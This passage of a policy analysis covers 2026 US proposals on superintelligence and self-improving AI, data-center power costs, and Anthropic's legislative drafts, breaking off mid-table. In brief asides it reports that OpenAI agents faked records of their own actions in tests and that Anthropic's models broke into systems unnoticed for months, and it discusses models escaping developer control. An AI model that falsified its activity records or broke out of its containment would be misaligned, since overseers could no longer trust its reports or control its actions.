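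The November proposal therefore appears to be a plan to turn part of the existing bill into a smaller one. Casar is its only known sponsor and has described its aim but not its wording. Reason noted that the September text uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so the new bill's definition cannot be taken from there.

Casar thinks some Republicans might support the narrower bill. Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon already oppose data centers (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), and both attended the September conference where Casar spoke. But opposing a data-center site, or supporting a ban on building data centers, doesn't commit anyone to a rule about research methods.

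Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a temporary ban on AI models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. His Human Control Over AI Act would keep the ban in place until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), which describes a summary Khanna gave CNBC in September.

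The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, activity logs or kill switches would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, which would partly address the problem that some developers are too small to pay for a catastrophe.

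Khanna consulted METR and two other safety nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research. His ban is easier to lift than the one on superintelligence. If the agency were convinced that a company could supervise self-improving models safely, it could allow the work without a new act of Congress.

### How the SAFE AI Act could limit automated research

The December 2026 discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast models' capabilities grow and would require meaningful human oversight. Together, these provisions could have much the same effect as a ban on fully automated AI research, although the bill does not ban superintelligence or self-improvement by name.

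A company could have its models propose experiments, write the code, run the training and use the results to plan the next round. If the oversight requirement covers this work, and "meaningful" oversight means that a person understands each important step and can reject it, the company cannot legally remove people from the process. Human review would also limit its speed. If the models proposed 1,000 experiments a day and a researcher could properly assess 20, the company would need 50 researchers to review them all, or it would have to run fewer experiments.

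Under a weaker reading, one employee could approve all 1,000 with a click, and the requirement would change almost nothing. The limit on capability growth would then matter more. For example, CAISI might bar a company from training a model that exceeds its predecessor by more than a set margin on a group of tests. The company could still automate its research but could not use all the speed it gained. Dario Amodei's proposed wait between models has a similar purpose.

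This approach lets officials adjust the limit as they learn more, but they could also set it too high to constrain any company. CAISI is part of an administration that opposes most restrictions on AI.

The bill's 18-month delay is another weakness, because at the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would improve as much in that time as they did in three years at the earlier rate. If that pace is still increasing, they would improve more.

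### What the proposals do about the main objections

The entries describe the named versions. Casar's skinny bill is missing because it has no wording to compare.

| Objection | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026 bill) | Human Control Over AI Act (September 2026 summary) | SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line is too vague | Defines superintelligence and lists six precursor traits, but not self-improvement | Names the banned behavior and leaves detailed standards to an agency | CAISI sets the bounds |
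| Nobody can check compliance | A new department monitors models; violators risk prison | Independent auditors work inside each lab | Government evaluators work inside each company |
| Rivals abroad would continue | Seeks agreements and export controls, without waiting for them | Seeks enforceable agreements and targeted export controls | Slows development instead of stopping it |
| Ordinary programming would be illegal | Covers any system able to automate AI research | The agency can approve the activity | Work under meaningful human oversight stays legal |

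### Can a law define the line?

Human cognitive ability has no agreed scale. AI models already beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics but still fail at tasks that an office worker finds easy, so a prosecutor and a company could disagree in good faith about whether a system "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The phrase "could lead to" is even vaguer. Such vagueness is a serious problem in a law with 20-year sentences, because US courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids.

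Supporters can reply that Congress often starts with a broad danger and lets an agency define the details. It also helps to use a measurable proxy for the danger. The FRONTIER Act uses the number of operations in training, and a California bill would use the share of computing power that a company devotes to self-improvement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (7 December 2026). It would cap that share for the five fastest-moving labs, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

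A cap on computing power gives companies a numerical limit, but someone still has to decide which computing counts toward it. The cap might count all the computing used to train a new model, or only the part that AI agents planned. It also does not limit improvements in algorithms, which allow more research with the same chips.

A US precedent shows the benefits and drawbacks of restricting research with an imprecise definition. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, until officials had a new review process in December 2017. Scientists complained that the pause also stopped useful work, and the government exempted several projects. The imprecise definition was tolerable partly because the penalty was a lost grant rather than prison. A ban on AI development could likewise start with civil orders and reserve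 criminal penalties for companies that defied them.

The line for the precursor traits is in the wrong place for a permanent ban, which is a bigger problem than its vagueness. Companies would have good reason to think their current models already cross it. OpenAI's agents faked records of their own actions during the summer's tests, which looks very much like a capacity to deceive humans.

### Can anyone check what happens inside a company?

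Experiments in automated AI research are harder to detect than nuclear tests, which shake the ground, because they look much like any other work on a company's servers. Anthropic missed three break-ins by its own models for months. An inspector would be looking for something less conspicuous than those break-ins, possibly at a company that wanted to hide it.

METR's assessment is the best answer to this objection, because it showed that a small outside group with access to internal metrics and staff could estimate how much AI was speeding up a company's research. Khanna's auditors or the SAFE AI Act's evaluators could do the same work continuously, with a legal right to the evidence. The largest training runs are also hard to hide from someone on site, because they occupy many thousands of chips for weeks.

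But Anthropic cooperated with METR voluntarily, and its employees might have been less open about "signs of life" if their answers could have sent a colleague to prison. Heavy penalties deter violations but also discourage the candor inspectors depend on, so any of these bills would work better with protection for employees who report problems. METR also made its estimate after the models had accelerated, whereas a regulator would want to know beforehand whether a research method would double the pace.

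Small experiments would be the hardest to police, because a company might develop a better training algorithm in a weekend on a few dozen chips. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching the company when it used that algorithm to train a large model.

### Would a ban simply help China?

Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On this view, a US ban would let a rival develop superintelligence first.

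Casar's reported answer was weak. He acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement, then said that voluntary commitments are "not how this works in any other industry". That is an argument for binding domestic rules, but his reported answer did not cover what happens if Chinese companies do not pause.

His side has two better answers. First, if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing and only reaches the danger sooner. Trump's argument assumes that the winner stays in control. Second, even if control is possible, a country that is far ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety, and a pause shorter than that lead would not put China in front. A permanent ban is harder to defend this way because any lead eventually runs out.

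In the long run, the Sanders and Casar bill therefore needs an agreement with China. Sanders has urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on limits that include a ban on superintelligence. Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wants a deal on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported. Export controls could slow Chinese developers in the meantime, though Jensen Huang's admission about smuggled chips suggests that the controls don't stop all shipments.

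In September, a group of foreign heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. *Statement* (Brakel, 2026), a reply on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, urged pressure on companies to limit self-improvement immediately. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Andy Burnham's warning in Britain and stresses the need for an urgent international agreement. But none of these leaders can bind the Chinese or American companies that build the most capable models.

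### Would the ban catch ordinary programming?

Engineers at AI companies use AI models to write and check code every day, which speeds up AI research. Reason argued that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would therefore outlaw models already in use. Much of the evidence came from the bill's sponsors, whose release stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", almost the same wording as the first banned trait. People could dispute what it means to "greatly" accelerate research, but "greatly" does not qualify "automate".

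Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how hard the distinction is to draw. In 2025, this AI system found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 percent. An AI system had thus improved the process Google uses to build AI. But engineers chose the problem and decided whether to use the answer, and such a small saving does not amount to a loss of control.

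The September bill would ban AI systems based on what they can do, so a model capable of automating research would be illegal even if a company used it only to answer customers' emails. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. As written, though, it could ban the general-purpose models that many medical researchers use.

A rule about how companies use a model avoids most of this problem. The SAFE AI Act's oversight requirement would allow a programmer to ask for code, read it and run it, but would prohibit an automated process from training the next model without review. Casar could make the same distinction in his skinny bill by banning research that no human directs, whatever model performs it. Congress would still have to decide how much supervision is enough when a person nominally supervises thousands of agents.

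## Bills to keep data-center power costs off household bills

One of the Democrats' bills on who pays to power data centers has come closer to becoming law than any bill on testing, liability or superintelligence. On 19 November 2026 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill that would speed up permits for energy projects and add rules to keep data centers' power costs off household bills, as Henderson (2026) reported in *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House*. Fourteen Democrats voted for it, but other Democrats want tougher terms, and some want data-center construction to stop.

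Nearly all the sponsors agree that data centers should pay the costs they cause. They disagree about which costs to count.

### How a data center changes a household's bill

A regulated utility asks a state commission to approve its costs, which include fuel, wages, power plants and lines. Customers repay the cost of plants and lines over decades, with a profit for the utility's investors. The commission divides the approved total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories. It usually assigns much of the fixed cost according to how much power each class uses when demand is highest, because the utility has to build enough equipment to meet that demand. It then sets rates meant to collect each class's share.

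If a utility builds a substation for a data center and the commission adds the cost to the total shared by all customers, households pay part of it even though their use hasn't changed. A regional grid operator divides the cost of a major power line among many utilities, so a household may also help pay for a line that serves a data center in another state.

Some regions also have a wholesale capacity market. PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., runs the largest. In its auctions, power plant owners offer to have their plants available in a future year. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity for the forecast peak plus a reserve, and the last offer it needs sets the price for all of them. The forecast includes data centers that haven't been built yet. When forecast demand grows faster than supply, capacity gets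 more expensive for every customer.

### A worked example

Suppose a utility's existing customers use 4,000 megawatts (MW) at peak and cover $800 million a year in fixed costs, or $200 per kilowatt (kW). A new data center will use 1,000 MW. What the existing customers then pay depends on how much the center adds to the utility's costs and how the commission divides the total.

| Case | Total fixed costs | Existing customers' rate per kW | Change in what they pay |
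|---|---|---|---|
| The center adds $300 million, and everyone pays the average rate | $1,100 million | $220 | $80 million more |
| The center adds $300 million and pays all of it | $1,100 million | $200 | None |
| The center adds $150 million, and everyone pays the average rate | $950 million | $190 | $40 million less |
| The utility spends the $300 million, but nobody builds the center | $1,100 million | $275 | $300 million more |

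A household that uses 3 kW at peak would pay $60 more a year in the first case and $225 more in the last. In the third case it would save $30.

Averaging costs across all customers raises existing customers' bills when a new data center costs more per kW to serve than they do. A data center can cost less to serve if the grid has spare capacity or if the center cuts its use during the busiest hours. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take on 76,000 MW of new demand if the new users cut about 0.25 percent of their yearly consumption.

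The third case also shows a weakness in the rule that a data center should pay the cost it adds. The center would pay $150 million under that rule but $190 million at the average rate, and the extra $40 million would lower everyone else's bills. A commission that wanted to protect households would charge the center whichever amount was higher, as federal regulators have long done for some transmission upgrades.

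The table leaves out the capacity market. PJM's capacity price rose from about $29 per MW per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, an increase of $88 per kW over a full year. Existing customers who bought 4,000 MW at the higher price would pay about $350 million more, even if the data center paid all of its own $300 million. Data centers caused only part of that increase, but it could easily cost households more than any substation.

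### How much data centers have added to bills

The best evidence of a large effect comes from PJM's independent market monitor, which recalculated auction results without data-center demand. It attributed more than $21 billion in costs to that demand over three auctions covering June 2025 to May 2028, according to *Van Hollen Leads New Bill to Ensure Americans Aren't Footing the Bill*, from Sen. Chris Van Hollen's office. Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitor, wrote that the price impacts "have been very large and are not reversible". Electricity costs in PJM rose 56 percent in 2025, according to an E&E News report republished in *ICYMI* by the advocacy group Climate Power. Other causes, such as more expensive natural gas, also contributed to that increase.

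Van Hollen's office also cites a projection by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that data centers will add $70 a month to the average PJM household's bill by 2028 through capacity costs alone. The monitor's figure of $21 billion, spread over three years and 67 million people, comes to about $104 per person a year. That is $22 a month for a household of 2.5 people, even if households also paid businesses' share. Capacity costs would therefore have to rise much further for the projection to be right.

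The Union of Concerned Scientists counted $7.7 billion of local transmission upgrades for data centers in PJM in 2024 and 2025. Customers repay such investments over decades, so one cannot add this figure directly to the yearly capacity costs.

*Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that wholesale prices near some data centers had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years. This is the most extreme case, and prices five years earlier were unusually low because of the pandemic. Gioino also cites an estimate by Cornell researchers that data-center operators pay about 38 percent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. In the worked example, even plain averaging would make the center pay $220 million of its $300 million, or 73 percent. If the Cornell estimate is right, commissions and grid operators are charging data centers less than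 they would if everyone paid the same rate.

Other studies found little harm, or even a benefit. In a 2025 comparison of US states, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. In North Dakota, demand grew by almost 40 percent while the inflation-adjusted price fell. The consultancy E3 estimated in a 2025 study commissioned by Amazon that a typical 100 MW Amazon data center paid its utility about $3.4 million a year more than it cost to serve. PYMNTS reported that the industry denies responsibility for rising prices.

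Most of this disagreement comes from differences in time and place. Wiser's data end in 2024, and the first of PJM's expensive capacity years began in June 2025. Before then, many utilities had spare capacity, as in the third case of the example, and new customers helped pay for it. The average price for all customers can also fall simply because data centers, which pay less per unit than households, buy a larger share of the electricity. In December 2024, the legislative audit commission in Virginia, the state with the most data centers, concluded that data centers were then paying their share but that their growth would probably raise other customers' costs.

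There is therefore good evidence that data centers have raised bills in PJM since 2025, but it does not support the claim that they have done so everywhere.

### What Congress can order

Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission. States regulate the retail rates that households pay, local power lines, and where power plants are built. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority.

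FERC can make a data center pay for a transmission upgrade, but a state commission decides how to divide the utility's other costs among customers, so it is difficult for Congress to promise lower household bills. House Republicans long questioned whether Congress should legislate on data centers at all, as Portuondo (2026) reported in *Republicans pivot to action on data center power costs*.

Congress wrote the division into law and could change it, for example by giving FERC more authority or regulating data centers directly. But the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal program. In a 1982 case about electricity rates, the Court let Congress require state commissions to consider federal standards, as long as the commissions could reject them. To make data centers pay "by law," as Schumer wants, Congress would therefore have to order FERC,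 the utilities or the data-center companies to act.

In December 2025, while FERC was drawing up rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) urged it to protect households from those users' grid costs. In June 2026, FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules for connecting data centers or justify the current ones.

### Tariffs that states have already approved

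Many state regulators have already approved large-load tariffs, which are separate rates and contracts for very big electricity users. These tariffs mainly guard against the last case in the example, in which a utility builds for a customer that never arrives or uses much less power than it requested.

| Utility and state | Applies to new users of | Minimum payment | Contract length |
|---|---|---|---|
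| AEP Ohio (approved July 2025) | More than 25 MW, for data centers | 85 percent of contracted demand | 12 years, including a build-up of up to 4 years |
| Indiana Michigan Power, Indiana (approved February 2025) | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW in total | 80 percent of contracted demand | 12 years after a build-up of up to 5 years |
| Evergy, Kansas (approved November 2025) | 75 MW | 80 percent of contracted demand | 12 years after a build-up of up to 5 years |
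| Dominion Energy, Virginia (approved November 2025, starts January 2027) | 25 MW | 85 percent for transmission and distribution, 60 percent for generation | 14 years |

Suppose the data center in the example signs up for 1,000 MW at $300 per kW but uses only half. Without a minimum payment, it would pay $150 million, and other customers would cover the other $150 million. With an 85 percent minimum, it would pay $255 million, and other customers would cover $45 million.

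Virginia's lower minimum for generation leaves other customers more exposed to costs, because power plants are expensive. The argument for a lower minimum is that a utility can sell spare electricity, but a power line to an empty site is useless.

These contracts also discourage speculative requests. Developers often ask several utilities for power for a single project, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported concern that utilities were overcounting planned data centers in their forecasts. After Ohio's regulators approved the AEP tariff, requests to connect data centers there fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. Some serious projects may have gone elsewhere, but such a large drop suggests many requests were never firm.

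This kind of tariff does much less to keep capacity-market costs off household bills. AEP Ohio's customers still pay PJM's capacity price, no matter how strict the utility's contracts with data centers are.

### The companies' pledges

In 2026, large technology companies and utilities signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to keep the cost of new energy infrastructure off other customers' bills. Latitude Media, which covers the energy industry, called the pledge a PR exercise.

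Some companies have made their own promises. Dario Amodei said the costs of powering Anthropic's models "should fall on Anthropic, not everyday Americans", and Microsoft committed to paying higher utility rates to cover its expansion, Techstrong.it reported. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need and, where it has not brought enough new generation online, to estimate and cover its effect on prices. Anthropic's promise goes further than most of the bills in Congress because it also covers wholesale price increases.

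But a household cannot enforce a pledge. A company that makes one can decide which costs count as its own, and it may rent computing from a data-center owner that has made no pledge. "Pledges are great, but show me the reality," said Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act and its stricter rivals

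The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would write parts of the pledge into law, by 417 votes to 3. The bill, from Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, would require states to consider a standard under which large users pay for the grid upgrades they cause. A state would have to begin its review within a year and finish within two, but could then reject the standard. Google, Microsoft and the industry's Data Center Coalition supported the bill.

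The Senate blocked the bill on 30 September, when it got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. According to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026), Schumer called it "toothless" and said Democrats wanted a mandatory rule. John Thune, the Republican leader, accused them of denying his party a win before the election. Both could be right, since the bill would probably have done little in states that already had large-load tariffs but would not have prevented Congress from passing a stronger one later.

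Most of the Democrats' alternatives give orders to someone who has to obey them.

| Bill and version | Sponsors | Large users covered | Who would receive the order | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340, as passed by the House in 2026) | Evans (R), Castor (D) | Large-load customers | State regulators | Consider a standard that makes large users pay |
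| Power for the People Act (S. 3682, January 2026) | Van Hollen (D) | Data centers | State regulators and FERC | States evaluate separate rates; FERC makes data centers pay for local transmission upgrades |
| GRID Act (S. 3852, February 2026) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 20 MW and above | Data-center owners | New centers use no power from the grid; existing ones leave it within 10 years |
| Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act (May 2026) | Schiff (D) | Above 50 MW | Large users | Pay for grid upgrades, arrange new generation and be able to cut demand |
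| GRID Savings Act (S. 5199, August 2026) | Heinrich (D) | 150 MW and above | FERC | Write connection rules that make large users pay and provide financial security |

The Real Estate Roundtable, a property-industry group, lists three narrower House bills. H.R. 6529 would require federal studies of the effect on ratepayers, H.R. 8033 would expand FERC's oversight, and H.R. 7977 would make large users cover their electricity costs. House members Greg Landsman of Ohio and Don Beyer of Virginia want FERC to hold a conference with operators and report on how to protect ratepayers, E&E News reported.

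Heinrich's bill matters most for 2027 because he is in line to chair the Senate's energy committee and has promised to make the bill a top priority (Siegel, 2026, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*). It would treat a large electricity user much like a new power plant, which already has to undergo a detailed study, pay for its connection and put down money to show that it is serious. Heinrich says this would apply rules that power plants have followed for two decades (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2026, *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay*).

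According to the committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*, large users would pay "up front" for upgrades to the wider network, but the comparison with power plants leaves open whether they would later be repaid. In some regions, power plants get this money back over time through credits on their transmission charges, and other customers end up with the cost. In others, including PJM, the plant bears the cost permanently. Heinrich's bill would protect households much better if FERC adopted PJM's approach for data centers.

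The financial security is simpler. If the center in the example had to guarantee the full $300 million before the utility started building, existing customers would pay nothing extra if the project failed. But the 150 MW threshold could encourage developers to split a large project into several 140 MW sites, each with its own connection.

Van Hollen's and Schiff's bills also try to reduce data centers' effect on wholesale prices. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that Schiff's would require large users to arrange new power generation before they connect to the transmission grid. Van Hollen's would reward data centers that bring their own generation and storage or agree to use power flexibly. If a center adds 1,000 MW of reliable supply and 1,000 MW of demand, the capacity auction should stay roughly in balance. Companies would still compete with everyone else for turbines and construction crews,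 and a new plant can take years to finish.

### Taking data centers off the grid

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further and disconnect data centers from the public grid. Their *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026) would require the owner of a new data center of 20 MW or more to get all its power, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid, starting 180 days after enactment. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

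Existing centers could stay connected for up to 10 years if the Secretary of Energy certified each year that they did not raise other customers' rates. The Secretary would have to examine capacity charges and wholesale energy prices as well as the cost of power lines. A center that did raise rates could still qualify by paying credits to offset the increase.

The certificate is the best part of the bill because it covers costs that most other proposals miss. But it would be hard to administer, because the Secretary would have to estimate every year what prices would have been without each center, and the owners would have good reason to dispute the estimates.

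The off-grid rule for new centers has larger drawbacks. An off-grid center needs its own spare generators, which sit idle most of the time, and it cannot sell surplus power to the public when the grid is short. Households would also lose the $40 million saving in the third case of the example, because the center would no longer help pay for existing lines. If many centers burned natural gas, they could still raise the price of gas for power plants and home heating. Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reported disagreement about the bill among AI and energy interests.

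### The permitting bill that passed the Senate

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed on 19 November, would mainly make federal permits quicker to get for energy and mining projects, including oil wells, pipelines, transmission lines, and solar and wind farms. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, is the lead sponsor, and Heinrich is also a sponsor. The Trump White House supports the bill.

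The data-center provisions would make large computing facilities pay the added cost of serving them. But the provisions would not protect customers from higher wholesale capacity and energy prices, according to an analysis by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy quoted in *This Is Chuck Schumer's Flimsy Excuse for Supporting Data Center Bill* (Jones, 2026). In PJM, then, the bill would not cover the costs behind the monitor's $21 billion. Columbia's analysts thought the faster permits could plausibly lower those costs eventually by increasing supply, but warned that the savings could take years and that customers might start paying for new infrastructure before it was finished.

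The bill has divided Democrats. The Senate first advanced it 73 to 25 on 9 November, while Hakeem Jeffries opposed it as written (Henderson, 2026, *Senate Advances Permitting Reform Bill In 73 To 25 Vote*). The sponsors had already amended it to address concerns about FERC's authority and consultation with tribes, but Democrats in both chambers wanted more changes (DiGangi, 2026, *Permitting bill advances in Senate*). Environmental groups called it a "dirty data center deal" and planned a protest outside Schumer's home (Common Dreams, 2026, *'No Blank Checks for Big Tech'*).

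Schumer voted to advance the bill on 18 November. In July he had told union leaders that Senate Democrats wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers'". The vote and the remark are the best guide to what he meant when he named electricity costs as a priority after the election. He wants a mandatory rule, but he was willing to support one that leaves out wholesale prices.

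After the Senate vote, Speaker Mike Johnson hoped to pass the bill in the House between Thanksgiving and the end of the Congress. If he succeeds, Democrats will begin 2027 with a federal rule on added costs and can concentrate on capacity prices. Otherwise, Heinrich can reintroduce the version that won 62 votes in the Senate, this time as chair.

### Proposals for a moratorium

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, want to stop data-center construction until Congress has regulated AI. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the moratorium bill with nine cosponsors on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

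The Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would prohibit building or upgrading any facility used to develop or run AI models "at scale". The prohibition would also cover facilities above 20 MW with the powerful server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. Work could not "proceed" either, so construction at half-finished sites would have to stop.

The halt would last until new laws met several conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and prevent AI from displacing workers. They would also have to let local communities reject new data centers and bar those centers from raising consumers' utility bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. No AI law now under discussion would meet all of these conditions. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting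 them, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, presumably to stop companies from building the same data centers abroad. Hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would cut off most foreign customers of US chip designers, including those in allied countries.

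A moratorium could raise the household bills it is meant to hold down. If construction stops after a utility has spent the $300 million in the example, its existing customers could face the rate of $275 per kW. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could avoid this by making developers pay for abandoned grid work. But a moratorium would also give PJM time to add supply before more demand arrives, which would probably help households by holding down capacity prices.

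Frank Pallone, the likely chair of House Energy and Commerce, called in June for a national moratorium on AI data centers until Congress finds a way to protect air, water and electricity bills, as his office reported in *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A month later, he told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that he would first pursue federal rules on pollution, siting and rates, and that a moratorium was a real possibility if those failed. His staff have been questioning companies about their energy use, and he has demanded emissions records and site visits from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which he called the least cooperative company.

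Few other leading Democrats have joined him. Jeffries declined to endorse the idea in June, and Castor, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, said, "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects someone to reintroduce a moratorium in 2027 but doubts it will get far (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). States have gone further than Congress. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, froze permits for the largest new data centers for up to a year, and Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, halted new grid connections until the state completes an audit.

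### What restrictions would cost in jobs and investment

Building-trades unions oppose moratoria because data centers employ many of their members. Virginia's audit commission found that about 1,500 people work on a typical large data center at the height of construction, but only about 50 work there full time once it opens. A moratorium would therefore mostly affect construction jobs, and a short one would delay many of them rather than eliminate them. Local governments could lose more, since data centers provided up to 31 percent of local revenue in the Virginia communities the commission studied.

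Moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned capacity expansion, according to an estimate attributed to Goldman Sachs. Affected projects would not necessarily be cancelled, because developers might wait a year, move to another state or accept stricter terms. If most projects moved elsewhere in the United States, the country would lose much less than 45 percent of the planned expansion.

Heinrich argues against moratoria because he thinks developers would move to "the places with the lowest standards", probably in communities with the least ability to resist. This is a good argument against a patchwork of state bans, but a weaker one against a national ban, because developers would have nowhere else in the country to go. The stronger objection to a national ban comes from Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, who has said a halt would slow American AI development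 while China continued, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*.

Both objections are weak against rules that only make data centers pay. In the worked example, the center would pay $300 million a year instead of $220 million. Building and equipping a 1,000 MW data center for AI costs roughly $50 billion, most of it for chips, so the extra $80 million a year equals about 0.16 percent of the investment. A company that had committed that much would be unlikely to abandon the project over the difference, but it might well do so if it had to wait several years for a connection.

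## What the AI companies are asking Congress for

The large technology companies mostly accept that they should pay for their own electricity, but they agree much less about rules for their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, but they want different things from the government. Anthropic's proposals also changed substantially between October and November 2026.

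### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the framework Anthropic had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026).

The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control.

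Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and that no other agency or official could suspend it. The federal law would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

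Much of Anthropic's draft resembles the July version of the FRONTIER Act, including its 72-hour deadline and a nearly identical harm threshold, but the draft omits that bill's licensed evaluators and emergency orders. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

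A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, so going to court need not be slow. The draft's instructions to the judge are a bigger problem. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might do so anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue that the text does not call for it. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would keep state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

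The draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Congress would have to pass another law to tighten the rules, although Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might fully automate its own improvement in 2027. Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because a Trump administration export-control directive led it to take its most advanced models offline for everyone earlier in 2026. A court hearing would protect a company from an arbitrary order like that. The FRONTIER Act's appeals process would too, and it would let the government act without waiting for a ruling.

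After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted the law to slow development.

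Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or evaluators they license would test the models. Other evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block any release, internal use or training that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public".

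The most novel proposal would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. The company could presumably keep using its older models for research in the meantime, so the wait would slow progress without stopping it.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the rule's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures come from the group's own model of AI progress and are very uncertain. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one.

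Amodei also wants an agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In September he suggested limiting the computing power used for AI research as an alternative. Lifland prefers that limit, which would not require officials to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

| | Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Amodei's outline (November 2026) |
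|---|---|---|
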